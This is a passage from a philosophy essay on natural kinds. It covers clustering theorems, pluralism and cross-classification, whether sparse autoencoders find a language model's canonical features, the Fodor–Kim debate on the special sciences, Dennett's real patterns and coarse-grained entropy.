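2. Place the houses so that distances within a village are tiny, distances between villages in the same valley are moderate, and distances between valleys are large. If the moderate distances are below the lower threshold for valleys and the large ones are above the upper threshold, the method returns the valleys.
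3. Enlarge the whole map until the moderate distances exceed the upper threshold for villages. If the distances within villages were tiny enough at the start, they are still below the lower threshold. The method now returns the villages.
4. But only the scale has changed, so a scale-invariant method should have given the same answer both times.

A method that meets the other two conditions therefore cannot return both a division and a finer version of it, but richness requires it to be able to.

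Kleinberg shows that any two of the conditions are compatible, using single linkage, a method that repeatedly joins the two closest groups. Which condition it fails depends on the rule for stopping. If it stops at a fixed number of groups, it fails richness. If it stops when the remaining groups are more than a kilometre apart, it fails scale invariance. If it stops at a fixed fraction of the largest distance on the map, it fails consistency, because moving one remote village farther away raises the cut-off and may merge two villages elsewhere. The popular method *k*-means, which assigns each point to the nearest of *k* centres, also fails consistency.

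This partly supports conventionalism, since the distances don't determine whether to look for villages or valleys, and someone has to decide which they want. But it doesn't show that the villages are just a product of the method, because both groupings are present in the distances.

The theorem's conditions are open to dispute, so it also doesn't show that good clustering is impossible. Richness is an especially demanding condition. *A Negative Impossibility Theorem* (2013) reports that if we replace richness with the requirement that the centres of the groups can fall anywhere in the space, some method meets all three conditions. Kleinberg's methods also use only distances. A geographer who found that people in each valley share a dialect would have a reason to prefer valleys for some purposes, and the theorem doesn't apply to such reasons.

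### Watson, Sterkenburg and Mollema on clustering

In 2023 the philosopher David Watson claimed that we learn to identify natural kinds through clustering algorithms, or something much like them. He is a pragmatist about kinds, so he allows that a coarse and a fine clustering may both be right, as answers to different questions. Tom Sterkenburg objected in the same journal, and Watson replied. In *Responding to the Watson-Sterkenburg debate on clustering algorithms and natural kinds*, Mollema (2024) describes the exchange and criticises both sides.

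Sterkenburg's main objection is that a clustering algorithm can't find natural kinds on its own, because someone must first choose a metric, which is a rule for measuring how far apart two items are. The same algorithm will group gold with tungsten if it compares metal samples only by density, but will separate them if it compares melting points. If its groups turn out to be natural kinds, the credit belongs to whoever chose the metric. Sterkenburg adds that clustering has no clear criteria of success, citing Kleinberg's theorem.

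Watson answered that clustering, or something very much like it, is essential to any effort to identify natural kinds. He said he never meant that every clustering algorithm finds them, which would be absurd. He argued that choices such as the metric have to count as part of the algorithm, or the notion of an algorithm becomes empty. Supervised learning also requires someone to decide which error to minimise. And we can judge clusters by whether they are stable, meaning they reappear when we resample the data, and whether they generalise to new data.

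This makes the claim safer but weaker. *Does clustering identify natural kinds?*, a short comment on the exchange, suggests that algorithms only construct clusters and that someone has to identify the clusters with kinds. Watson himself says that other methods must corroborate the results, for instance by testing whether patients with different subtypes of a disease differ in survival time.

Sterkenburg is right about the metric. A person chose it, even if we call the choice part of the algorithm. Stability doesn't help much, because resampling doesn't change the metric, and a cluster of gold and tungsten based on density will reappear in every new batch of samples. Watson's survival test is better because it can show that we chose a metric badly, provided that survival was not one of the measurements used to form the clusters. If patients grouped by gene activity also differ in survival,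 we have learned something that we didn't put into the grouping.

Mollema thinks Sterkenburg is too severe. If kinds are relative to purposes, as Sterkenburg and Watson both accept, then whether a cluster is a kind is an empirical question, and imperfect algorithms can help to answer it. But Mollema also thinks Watson overrates people. We use the word "water" for liquids that contain much besides H2O, so the clustering in ordinary thought finds only kinds, not natural kinds. The example is not very strong, since a loosely used word may still track a real substance. But it does count against inferring natural kinds from everyday vocabulary, and models that learn from everyday text start with that vocabulary.

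### Whether information theory escapes the choice of space

A metric belongs to a space, and we choose the space too. The cognitive scientist Peter Gärdenfors proposed that natural properties correspond to convex regions of a conceptual space, such as the space of colours. A region is convex if everything between any two of its points also lies in it. Green is convex, but grue isn't once we add a dimension for time, because its region splits at the date in its definition. If we instead draw the space so that green and blue swap places at that date, grue's region is in one piece and green's is split. Scholz and Vosgerau report that Gärdenfors saw the danger of people choosing a space to make their favourite properties count as natural. Like Quine, he relies on evolution to keep our sense of similarity in line with the world. Scholz and Vosgerau reply that this explains why our concepts are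 useful but doesn't connect them with the world in the way that naturalness requires.

In 2026, a commenter on *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, an online post about AI, raised the same problem. The post describes concepts as clusters in "thingspace", a space whose dimensions are the features by which we compare things. The commenter objected that colours that cluster tightly in one coordinate system often don't in another. Screens, for instance, mix colours from red, green and blue light, each on a scale from 0 to 255. The colours (5, 0, 0), (0, 5, 0) and (0, 0, 5) are very close together on these scales, and all three look black. If we describe the same colours by hue, saturation and lightness, their hues are 0, 120 and 240 degrees, as far apart as three hues can be. The commenter concluded that there are natural clusters only if there is a natural space.

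Another commenter replied that research on natural abstractions avoids the problem by using information theory, which works with probabilities instead of distances. Researchers define natural latents, the central variables in that work, in terms of probabilities. The commenter gave the example of dots drawn from a mixture of two bell-shaped distributions and then put through a smooth, invertible warp. The warped dots form no visible clusters, but their shortest description still includes two sources, which lets us guess fairly well which source each dot came from.

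Part of this reply is correct. If *X* is a dot's position, *Z* is its source and *T* is an invertible warp, then

*I*(*T*(*X*); *Z*) = *I*(*X*; *Z*),

where *I* is mutual information, a measure of how much one variable tells us about another. An invertible warp loses nothing, so the dots carry as much information about their sources after it as before. Distances have no such guarantee.

However, the equation takes *Z* as given, and the dots have no labels. To discover that there are two sources, we have to assume something about the warp. In one dimension, let Φ(*x*) be the probability that a draw from a single bell curve falls below *x*, and let *F*(*x*) be the same probability for the two-source mixture. The warp that sends *x* to *F*⁻¹(Φ(*x*)) is smooth and invertible, and it turns draws from the bell curve into draws with exactly the mixture's distribution. So the same dots could have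 come from one source and a different warp. We prefer two sources because that description is shorter, but length depends on the language, as with "green" and "grue". Switching between two general-purpose programming languages changes the length of the shortest description by at most a fixed amount, however many dots there are. But for any given set of dots, someone can devise a language in which the one-source description is shorter.

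Before any calculation, someone also chooses what to measure and which cases to sample. No later step can recover what the instruments left out. For example, a camera that records only brightness can't separate a red from an equally bright green. The choice of cases determines the probabilities the calculation starts from. If every emerald in the sample comes from before 2050, every quantity in information theory is the same for "green" as for "grue".

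## Pluralism and categories that cut across one another

Conventionalists rely on the fact that people can sort the same things in several useful ways. Pluralists accept this, but many think that each of these ways can follow a real division. The table below gives a simple example from biology, with six animals sorted by descent in the rows and by ecological role in the columns.

| | Predators | Plant-eaters |
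|---|---|---|
| **Mammals** | wolf | rabbit |
| **Birds** | golden eagle | goose |
| **Fish** | pike | grass carp |

The wolf is a mammal and a predator, the rabbit is a mammal but not a predator, and the pike is a predator but not a mammal. The two groups overlap, but neither contains the other, which philosophers call cross-classification. Both groups are projectible, but for different properties. If we learn that an unfamiliar animal is a mammal, we can expect it to have hair and to feed its young milk. If we learn that it is a predator, we can expect it to be scarcer than its prey and to carry more of any pollutant, such as mercury, that builds up along a food chain.

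### The hierarchy thesis

Some realists deny that both groups can be natural kinds. According to the hierarchy thesis, two natural kinds can share members only if they are the same kind or one is a subkind of the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy names Thomas Kuhn and Brian Ellis as defenders and gives Linnaeus's system as the model. In that system, no organism belongs to two species or two genera, and a genus that includes one member of a species includes them all. In *Complexity Begets Crosscutting, Dooms Hierarchy*, Havstad rejects the thesis and identifies two claims in it, that there is only one taxonomy of natural kinds and that each kind has exactly one place in that taxonomy.

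Under Kuhn's version, the no-overlap principle, two words for kinds may apply to the same thing only if one is more general than the other, as "mammal" is more general than "dog". If an animal turned out to be both a dog and a cat, speakers would have conflicting expectations about it and would have to redraw their categories. This is plausible for dogs and cats, but "mammal" and "predator" don't give us conflicting expectations about the wolf. Kuhn's reason therefore supports banning overlap within one system of classification, but not between different systems.

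Ellis needs the thesis that natural kinds do not cut across one another because he is an essentialist. If a thing belonged to two overlapping kinds, each with its own essence, it would be hard to say which essence made it the thing it is, and the answer might depend on our interests. Khalidi, in *Carving nature at the joints*, argues that one attempt to derive essentialism assumes that scientific categories never overlap in this way. He rejects the assumption because sciences use overlapping categories side by side, and concludes that classification is relative to interests.

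*Natural Categories and Human Kinds* gives the example of classifying atoms by atomic number and by mass. Chemists sort atoms by the number of protons, which groups carbon-12 with carbon-14. Nuclear physicists also sort them by the total number of protons and neutrons, which groups carbon-14 with nitrogen-14. The number of protons largely determines how an atom bonds, while the total indicates roughly how big its nucleus is and stays the same when carbon-14 decays into nitrogen-14.

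A defender of the thesis could reply that "atoms with 14 protons and neutrons" is not a kind, just as the class of negatively charged things is not. This is reasonable, since these atoms have little in common apart from their nuclear properties. The reply works less well in biochemistry, from which Emma Tobin and Matthew Slater have both drawn examples. Most enzymes are proteins, but some are RNA molecules, and many proteins, such as the collagen in skin, are not enzymes. Yet it would be odd to deny that either "enzyme" or "protein" is a proper kind. Slater also points out, in *Macromolecular Pluralism*, that the same chain of amino acids can fold into different shapes with different functions, so sorting proteins by sequence gives different groups than sorting them by shape.

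The hierarchy thesis may still hold for the most basic particles, but requiring all natural kinds to fit it would exclude too many of the categories that successful sciences use.

### Dupré's promiscuous realism

John Dupré's promiscuous realism (1993) is more radical. He argues that there are countless legitimate ways to sort the world into kinds, and that which one we use depends on what we want to know. He accepts that the members of a kind share properties, but denies that these properties must be intrinsic, or that kinds must form a hierarchy or have sharp boundaries.

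Dupré applies this to everyday categories as well as scientific ones. Gardeners call callas and cannas lilies, but botanists place neither in the genus *Lilium*. Cooks count tomatoes as vegetables, though botanically they are fruits. Dupré thinks the gardener and the cook are as right as the botanist. Some kitchen categories reflect real chemical similarities. Garlic and horseradish belong to distant plant families, but cooks can group both as pungent because they release sharp-tasting sulphur compounds when crushed. "Vegetable" is a weaker case, because it supports few predictions outside the kitchen.

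Species are a better test, because biologists themselves disagree about how to define them. Ereshefsky and Reydon, in *The Grounded Functionality Account of Natural Kinds*, describe several approaches:

- Ernst Mayr's biological species concept puts sexual organisms in the same species if they interbreed. It assigns asexual organisms to no species at all.
- Taxonomists who classify by history treat species as branches on the tree of life.
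- Microbiologists commonly use a set of genetic markers, chosen because they yield stable groups that other laboratories can identify.

These approaches can classify the same organisms differently. When a river cuts off part of a population, the isolated animals may start a new branch on the tree of life while remaining almost identical to their relatives for a very long time. They then count as a separate species by history but not by similarity. Larger groups can also cut across one another. Crocodiles are more closely related to birds than to lizards, so classifying only by descent puts them with birds. A taxonomist who also considers how far each group has diverged in its adaptations can put them with lizards.

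This supports pluralism, but not the idea that every serious proposal is equally good. In the early twentieth century, many biologists switched from sorting animals by appearance to sorting them by which ones interbreed. Ereshefsky and Reydon regard this as progress, because the older method had grouped similar-looking males of different species together. Biologists still use several species concepts, but each had to withstand scrutiny that others failed.

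Promiscuous realism resembles conventionalism in giving our interests a role in classification, but for Dupré those interests only decide which similarities we record. If everyone lost interest in food chains, biologists would stop using the word "predator", but pike would still contain more mercury than grass carp. A conventionalist can accept this and still hold that "predator" is a legitimate category only because we care about such facts. Dupré holds that the similarities themselves are enough to make it legitimate.

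### Does pluralism let in too much?

If real similarities are enough to make a group a real kind, it is hard to see which groups Dupré could exclude. Watanabe's ugly duckling theorem showed that any two things share as many properties as any other two if we count every property. So pluralists have to say which similarities matter, and for what.

Ereshefsky and Reydon require that a classification achieve the aims for which scientists introduced it, and that its success depend on the world and not merely on what people think or decide. Phenetics, a school of taxonomy popular in the 1960s, fails the first condition. Its followers sorted organisms by overall similarity to keep theory out of their classification. But organisms are similar in indefinitely many ways, so the pheneticists needed theory to choose which traits to compare.

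The category "Canadian permanent resident" fails the second condition, because legislation alone determines who belongs to it. A psychiatric disorder can meet the condition and be a natural kind on this account even if its boundaries shift with what doctors believe about it, because researchers can still form hypotheses about it and turn out to be wrong.

Ereshefsky and Reydon's account deliberately sets no single aim for all of science. Khalidi requires natural kinds to have a causal structure, but some microbiologists chose their genetic markers for stability, not to reveal causes. Ereshefsky and Reydon see no reason to call the resulting classification defective if it does what those microbiologists need.

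These conditions still admit some strange kinds. Li's periodic table of doorknobs achieves a manufacturer's aims, and its success depends on what doorknobs are made of. Ereshefsky and Reydon could exclude it by counting only the aims of inquiry, but they see it as an advantage that their account can include practical and moral aims. Franklin-Hall is stricter and keeps only categories that would also serve inquirers somewhat different from us. Ereshefsky and Reydon object that nobody can check which categories merely possible inquirers would choose. The objection is fair for hypothetical inquirers, but engineers can train networks for different aims and examine the categories they learn.

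### Two classifications in one network

A trained network can sort animals in more than one way at once. Suppose one of its layers represents each animal by two numbers. The first is positive for mammals and negative for birds, and the second is positive for sea animals and negative for land animals.

| Animal | Descent | Habitat |
|---|---|---|
| Dolphin | +1 | +1 |
| Wolf | +1 | −1 |
| Penguin | −1 | +1 |
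| Ostrich | −1 | −1 |

The next layer gives the two numbers weights *a* and *b* and computes a score:

score = *a* × descent + *b* × habitat.

With *a* = 1 and *b* = 0, the dolphin and the wolf score +1 and the two birds score −1. With *a* = 0 and *b* = 1, the dolphin and the penguin score +1 and the two land animals score −1. The four points are in the same places both times. Training to predict which animals lay eggs will favour the first pair of weights, and training to predict which ones eat fish will favour the second.

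Distances can hide one of the two classifications. In the table, the dolphin is equally far from the wolf and the penguin. If training triples the habitat numbers, the penguin becomes the dolphin's nearest neighbour and the animals appear to be sorted by habitat. But the weights *a* = 1 and *b* = 0 still separate mammals from birds perfectly.

No weights can put the dolphin and the ostrich on one side of a threshold and the wolf and the penguin on the other, because each pair's scores always add up to zero. If both animals in one pair scored above the threshold and both in the other scored below it, the two sums would differ. With this arrangement of points, weights and a threshold can therefore produce only two of the three ways to split the animals into equal halves. The third would take further computation.

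In real networks, such directions rarely match single units. One unit might encode the sum of descent and habitat and another the difference. Neither unit alone then separates mammals from birds, but adding the two together does. Networks also represent many more features than they have units. Researchers therefore have to search for the directions, and the results may depend on how they search.

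### Looking for the network's own list

The most popular tool for this search is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite the first network's vectors. It turns each vector *h* into a sum of directions from a long list, or dictionary:

*h* ≈ *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + … + *f*ₘ*d*ₘ.

Each *d* is a dictionary entry, and the number in front of it measures how strongly that entry is present. Training rewards accurate sums that use few entries, so nearly all of these numbers are zero for any one text. Researchers then read the texts that activate an entry and describe what the texts share, such as a mention of cats.

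Some researchers hoped that a large enough dictionary would list the categories the network itself uses. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) call such a list canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic, meaning that no entry breaks down into simpler ones. They trained dictionaries of eight sizes, from 768 to 98,304 entries, on GPT-2, a small language model, and studied two more on Google's Gemma 2.

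"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" tests whether a dictionary is complete by inserting entries from a larger dictionary into a smaller one. Some entries only duplicated what was already there, but others made reconstructions of the model's activations more accurate, so the smaller dictionary had missed something. To test whether entries are atomic, the paper trains another sparse autoencoder on a dictionary's 49,152 entries. It split an entry for Albert Einstein into parts that included science, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E. Given descriptions of an entry's parts, a language model picked the correct entry from five options 73% of the time, against 20% for guessing. But the parts accounted for only about 55% of the variation among the entries, so the decompositions are far from complete.

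The animals in the first table show why a larger dictionary may contain compounds. A dictionary with five entries (mammal, bird, fish, predator and plant-eater) needs two of them to describe a wolf, while one with six entries, one for each cell of the table, needs only one. Because training rewards using few entries at a time, a large enough dictionary may learn "predatory mammal" instead of "predator" and "mammal". The method can thus replace two classifications that cut across each other with a single set of groups that don't overlap, even if the network itself uses both classifications.

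Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, also found evidence against a unique set of features. They trained pairs of dictionaries on the same vectors, changing only the random starting weights. They matched the entries of the two dictionaries one to one and counted a pair as shared if its directions had a cosine of at least 0.7, where 1 means the same direction. The dictionaries shared 42% of their entries for a small model, Pythia 160M, and 30% for Llama 3 8B, where each dictionary had about 131,000 entries. Even with nine dictionaries for Pythia, about 35% of the entries in a typical dictionary appeared in none of the others, and some of these had clear descriptions. Paulo and Belrose concluded that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up a network's vectors rather than a list of the features the network truly uses.

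### Replies to the 2025 results

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, replied that better training choices give much more consistent dictionaries. On vectors from a language model, they reached an average similarity of 0.80 between matched entries. This doesn't directly contradict the 30%, which is the share of pairs above a threshold rather than an average. They also made artificial data from 16 known directions, and one type of sparse autoencoder recovered these almost perfectly, with a score of 0.97. So a sparse autoencoder can find a true list if there is one and the autoencoder's settings match the data, but nobody knows the true number of entries for a real network.

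Lack of data explains some of the disagreement. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared dictionaries for Gemma 2 trained on less data with a reference dictionary trained on 500 million vectors. Only 2% of entries strictly matched the reference after training on 5 million vectors, and 29% did after 50 million. Yet the dictionary trained on the least data reproduced the network's behaviour almost as well as the reference did, so accuracy alone is weak evidence that a dictionary has the right entries.

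But more training does not remove all the disagreement. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 dictionaries on GPT-2 from different starting weights. About 52% of the entries reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% in almost none. The stable entries contributed most to reproducing the vectors. The unstable entries pointed in different directions in each run but covered nearly the same region of the space. When the experiment was repeated on a GPT-2 with random weights, the stable share fell sharply, which suggests that stable entries reflect something the network has learned.

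Another explanation is that language models arrange some concepts along curves and surfaces rather than single directions. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) study such concepts in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* The days of the week, for example, form a loop. A dictionary has to cover the loop with separate entries, and many ways of doing so are equally good.

The strongest case for a privileged list comes from Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. (This is the Kleinberg of the clustering theorem.) They assume that there is a list of directions from which the network builds every vector exactly, using at most *K* of them at a time, and that the inputs explore every combination of *K* directions richly enough. They then prove that:

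- no other dictionary can describe all the vectors exactly with fewer than *K* entries at a time,
- any dictionary with the same length and the same limit *K* is the same list in a different order, and
- any shorter dictionary needs at least 2*K* entries for some vector.

Their theory also predicts that a dictionary too small to hold the whole list will still recover many of its most common members. They tested this on two models that turn texts into vectors. About 70% of the directions in dictionaries with 4,096 entries had a match in each of five larger dictionaries. Dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared between 26% and 59% of their directions. The overlap was at most 15% with principal component analysis, an older method that picks the directions of greatest variation.

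These results are evidence against the idea that the entries are arbitrary. They don't establish that a complete list exists, since the theorem assumes one, and about 30% of the directions in the smaller dictionaries did not persist. The level of detail is also partly a human choice. Zhang and Wang (2026) note in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* that we must decide how finely to divide concepts before we can say whether an entry stands for one concept.

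### A plural world or an imperfect tool?

The disagreement between dictionaries is poor evidence for Dupré's view that different interests lead to different legitimate classifications. Paulo and Belrose changed only the random starting weights and kept the network, the data and the training objective the same, so their experiment did not compare different interests, such as those of a cook and a botanist. It shows that the method has several solutions, and the later work suggests that scarce data, curved concepts and freedom in the choice of axes account for part of the variation.

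The effect of dictionary size is closer to what pluralists mean, because researchers choose the size to suit their task. But much of this effect is a difference between coarse and fine categories, which the hierarchy thesis allows. For example, Peng and colleagues found an entry for food, a narrower one for potatoes and a still narrower one for hash browns, which are nested and so do not cut across one another.

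Even a unique list of features would not refute pluralism, because a network's only list could include both "mammal" and "predator". Peng and colleagues tested how well their dictionaries recovered categories from three hierarchies, which sorted words by their first letters, cities by their location and organisms by their biological classification. The two largest dictionaries recovered both broad and narrow categories best. Each hierarchy is nested, but its categories cut across those of the others. For example, the names that begin with "a" include both a city, Athens, and an animal, the aardvark.

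This result is better evidence for pluralism than the unstable entries are. But the models learned from texts by people who already use all three systems, so the result may reflect how people classify things rather than divisions in nature.

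## Whether the special sciences have kinds of their own

The special sciences are all the sciences other than fundamental physics. They include psychology, economics and biology, which has categories such as "predator" and "mammal". Everything these sciences study consists of particles, but *Special Sciences* (Fodor, 1974) argues that many of their categories are neither physical categories under other names nor conveniences for people who can't keep track of the particles.

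### Fodor's argument from money

Fodor's target was reductionism, the view that the laws of every other science reduce to laws of physics. Suppose economics has a law that situations of kind S₁ bring about situations of kind S₂. To reduce it, we need physical kinds P₁ and P₂ for which these are also laws:

- S₁ ↔ P₁ and S₂ ↔ P₂ (the "bridge laws", by which the economic and physical kinds always go together)
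- P₁ → P₂ (a law of physics)

His example is Gresham's law, that bad money drives out good. If two sorts of money have the same official value but one contains more valuable material, people spend the worse sort and keep the better. In 1641 the Dutch authorities in what is now New York complained that rough wampum (shell beads used as money) was circulating while polished wampum disappeared. After the United States took the silver out of its quarters in 1965, the old silver ones soon vanished from people's change.

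Fodor's argument goes as follows.

1. If reductionism is true, every kind in a special science coincides, as a matter of law, with a kind in physics. (A kind, for Fodor, is roughly a category that appears in a science's laws.)
2. The special sciences often generalise about events whose physical descriptions have nothing in common. People can pay with wampum, with dollar bills or by signing a cheque.
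3. Whether the physical descriptions have anything in common often makes no difference to whether such a generalisation is true or how well the evidence supports it.
4. A physical description of all payments would therefore be a long list joined by "or".
5. Such a list is almost certainly not a kind in physics, because no law of physics mentions it.
6. So "payment" is very probably a kind in economics that matches no kind in physics, and reductionism is very probably false.

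Fodor did not think this was a proof, because the payments might all turn out to share some physical property that appears in a law. He called that possibility "an accident on a cosmic scale". Even a complete list of every payment ever made would not give the reductionist a bridge law, because a bridge law must also cover the kinds of money that people could have invented but didn't.

Step 5 needs more support, because if physics has a law about each item on the list, it seems we could join these laws into one. Fodor replies that it is a law that sunlight on green plants produces carbohydrates, and a law that friction produces heat, but not a further law that sunlight-on-plants-or-friction produces carbohydrates-or-heat. This is persuasive, though he admits that he explains kinds by laws and would have to explain laws partly by kinds.

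None of this requires anything non-physical, since each payment is a physical event. The physical variety within a kind such as money also explains why the laws of special sciences have exceptions when those of physics may have none. If a village used fresh eggs as its better money, nobody could hoard them for long, and Gresham's law would fail there for biochemical reasons. Economists could avoid all exceptions by treating each physical sort of money as a separate kind, but then they would have no general law.

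### Kim's objection from jade

Philosophers call a higher-level kind multiply realisable when it can have many physical make-ups. Kim (1992), in *Multiple Realization and the Metaphysics of Reduction*, accepted that mental states are multiply realisable, but argued that this threatens psychology instead of protecting it.

His example is jade, which can be either of two minerals, jadeite or nephrite. Suppose people have examined millions of pieces of jade and found them all green, but records then show that every piece was jadeite. We would have excellent evidence that jadeite is green and none about nephrite. "Jade is green" is just two laws joined together, one about each mineral, and "jade" is not projectible.

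*Anti-Reductionism Slaps Back* (Block 1996) gives a medical version, in which 50,000 patients with arthritis all improve on ibuprofen. Each also belongs to the group "people with arthritis or lupus". If that group were projectible, the same records would support giving ibuprofen to people with lupus, though none of the patients was known to have it.

One might object that we can split any category this way, for example emeralds into African and non-African. Kim replies that African and non-African emeralds are similar in the way induction requires, while jadeite and nephrite are not. His reply seems right, but it relies on the notion of similarity that Quine could not define.

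Kim thinks pain is like jade. Suppose one brain state realises pain in humans, another in reptiles and a third in Martians. Then it is a law that a creature is in pain exactly when it is in one of these three states, so pain and the list of states are either both projectible or both not. If both are, nothing prevents us from reducing pain to the list. Kim favours the view that neither is, because the list is too mixed. If sharp pains at random intervals make humans anxious, that is because of how human brains are wired, and we have no reason to expect the same of Martians. On this view, humans and reptiles would each have their own psychology, but there would be no general science of pain.

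### Replies to Kim

Fodor replied in 1997 that the list of things that could be jade is closed, because it includes only jadeite and nephrite, while the list for pain is open, because creatures that have never existed could feel pain. Block, who reports this reply, thinks it helps Kim, since an open-ended list is even less likely to be projectible. Fodor also asked why, if physics is complete, there is anything except physics. In *Why is there Anything Except Physics*, Loewer (2009) interprets Fodor's work as answering that the autonomy of the special sciences is a fact about the world rather than about the limits of our knowledge, and calls this answer immensely implausible.

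Block's own reply is more modest. He doubts that the physical states on the list are as different as Kim assumes. The laws of nature restrict what can think, so teacups do so only in Disney films, and natural selection, learning and design restrict it further. Eyes, for example, have evolved more than once, and each time they had to bring light to a sensitive surface without losing the information in it, which few materials allow. So if evolution has linked random pain with anxiety in us, we have some reason to expect the same link in other creatures that evolved under similar pressures.

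Lawrence Shapiro raises a different objection to this. If all the physical states share some causal feature that enables them to do the same job, then the higher-level kind is reducible to that feature. Rosenberg (2001) answers that Shapiro has overlooked natural selection, the main source of multiple realisation in nature. Natural selection preserves whatever works, regardless of the mechanism, so the states can differ in causally important ways.

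Money is a better example for Fodor than pain. A stone's colour depends on its chemistry, so we can learn little about nephrite by studying jadeite. But Gresham's law depends on what people do when sellers must accept two sorts of money at the same value, and people do the same with shell beads as with silver quarters. Evidence about one therefore carries over to the other. Kim could reply that it carries over only because the colonists who used beads and the Americans who used quarters in 1965 had the same sort of brain. Block expects him to treat economics this way, as mathematics combined with a science of human beings. Even then, "money" remains projectible although its physical forms have nothing relevant in common. Kim's objection instead casts doubt on a single psychology for every possible mind.

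Fodor's conclusion is also narrower than many people think. *The Multiple Realizability Argument Against Reductionism* (Sober 1999) criticises the common belief that multiple realisability refutes two further claims: that physics can explain every event the special sciences explain, and that it can explain their laws. Perhaps physics could explain, atom by atom, why every silver quarter disappeared, but someone who had only that explanation would not know to expect the same of polished beads.

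### Dennett's test for a real pattern

Fodor left the notion of a law unexplained. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) asked whether beliefs are real and proposed a test that doesn't depend on that notion. A pattern exists in some data if the data can be described in less space than a complete list would take, even if no one has thought of that description.

His example is a picture of 900 dots in ten rows of ninety. Each row has ten black dots, then ten white, then ten black, and so on, which produces five black bars. Sending someone the picture by listing the colour of every dot takes 900 bits, but describing the bars takes far fewer.

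Now suppose that a faulty printer gives each dot the wrong colour with probability *p*. We can still describe the bars, but we must add corrections. With the best possible code, these take on average

900 × [−*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*)] bits.

| Chance that a dot is wrong | Bits for corrections | Bits saved |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 73 | 827 |
| 10% | 422 | 478 |
| 25% | 730 | 170 |
| 50% | 900 | 0 |

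We also have to subtract the bits needed to describe the bars from the savings, so at 50% the description is slightly longer than the list. By Dennett's test, the picture no longer contains the bars, even though the printer started from them.

The figure of 422 depends on an efficient code for the corrections. The sender numbers every possible set of ninety dots and sends the number of the set that needs correcting. There are about 2⁴¹⁸ such sets, so this takes about 418 bits, plus a few to say how many dots are wrong. Numbering the dots and listing each wrong one would take 10 bits per dot, or 900 bits for all ninety, which would save nothing.

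The same data can contain several real patterns. In Dennett's example, Jones and Brown bet on the next dot in a pattern of bars. Jones assumes that the bars continue and allows for many errors. Brown has found some order in what Jones treats as noise, so his predictions take more work but are wrong only 5% of the time. Both can get rich, and which pattern is better depends on how much errors and calculations cost. Unlike them, an astrologer can't get rich by betting on the patterns in a horoscope, though he can by selling horoscopes.

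Dennett takes a richer example from John Horton Conway's Game of Life. Each cell on the game's grid is on or off, and time advances in ticks. A cell with exactly two of its eight neighbours on stays as it is at the next tick. A cell with exactly three is on at the next tick, and any other cell is off. This rule is the entire physics of the grid, and it includes nothing about movement. Yet a pattern of five cells called a glider reappears one cell further along a diagonal every four ticks. Anyone who knows about gliders can predict where one will go without applying the rule to each cell, as long as nothing gets in its way. Like Gresham's law, this prediction has exceptions, although the underlying rule has none.

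People have also shown that gliders and similar objects can form a computer of about ten trillion cells that could play chess. An observer who realised this could often predict what the cells would do by looking for a good chess move.

### How much depends on the code

In *Every Thing Must Go* (2007), James Ladyman and Don Ross turned Dennett's test into a theory of everything that exists, in which electrons and markets are both real patterns. They measure the computing needed to recover the data as well as the length of the description, and they add two requirements. A real pattern must be projectible, and no other real pattern may supply the same information with less computing. The second requirement excludes an "object" composed of someone's left nostril, the capital of Namibia and Miles Davis's last trumpet solo, because we can't learn anything about it that we couldn't learn from the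 three separately.

The main worry about any such theory is that the length of the shortest description depends on the language, which is the problem "grue" raised. Dennett considers a code that gives each of his pictures a one-letter name. He replies that a code must work for every possible picture of 900 dots, and that some names would then be as long as the list. But this reply is not enough, because a code can work for every picture and still give a random one a short name. For example, a code could use the single digit 0 for one picture of random confetti, and 1 followed by the full list for every other picture. It would describe the confetti in one bit and everything else in 901.

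Ladyman and Ross can exclude the confetti, because its short name doesn't help us predict any dots beyond the edge of the picture. They have more trouble excluding a language like Goodman's, in which the shortest description of the bars has black and white change places after the 900th dot. That description fits the picture perfectly and makes a definite prediction that only more dots can show to be false.

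An observer who chooses a code chooses which patterns to look for, but not whether the data contain them. There are 2⁹⁰⁰ possible 900-bit pictures and fewer than 2⁸⁹¹ descriptions of 890 bits or less, so any code can save ten bits or more on fewer than one picture in 512. If we choose the code before we see the picture, a large saving is therefore very unlikely to be luck.

People can also miss a pattern because of how it is encoded. Dennett suggests dividing the 900 dots into groups of four and writing each group as one of sixteen symbols. With 10% noise, about a third of the symbols would be wrong, and few people would notice any bars. But the bars would still be there, and someone who converted the symbols back into dots would see them.

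### Scales within physics

Fodor contrasted the special sciences with physics, but physics also uses different theories at different scales. The match between kinds isn't simple even in the most famous reduction, that of thermodynamics, the science of heat, to statistical mechanics, which studies very large numbers of particles. In a thin gas, temperature corresponds to the average energy of the molecules' motion, but a box full of light also has a temperature, though it contains no molecules.

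Entropy shows more clearly where choices come in. Ludwig Boltzmann's formula for it is

*S* = *k* log *W*,

where *k* is a constant and *W* is the number of arrangements of the particles that give the same large-scale state. Since positions and speeds vary continuously, there are infinitely many arrangements. Physicists therefore divide the possibilities into small cells and count the cells, which they call coarse-graining. Nothing in classical mechanics determines the size of the cells, so the value of *S* is partly a matter of choice.

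The choice of cell size matters less than it seems to. If we halve the size of every cell, *S* goes up by the same amount for every state of a given gas, so the differences in entropy, which experiments measure, stay the same.

Entropy depends more on which arrangements we count as the same large-scale state. Suppose we remove a partition between equal amounts of two isotopes of a gas at the same temperature and pressure. A chemist whose instruments can't distinguish the isotopes finds no change in entropy, while one who can distinguish them finds an increase of 2*Nk* log 2, where *N* is the number of atoms on each side. Both are right about how much useful work they could have obtained from the mixing. The second chemist could have obtained some by using a membrane that lets only one isotope through, and the first could not. Entropy is therefore relative to the differences an observer can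 detect and control, but once these are fixed, its value is not a matter of choice.

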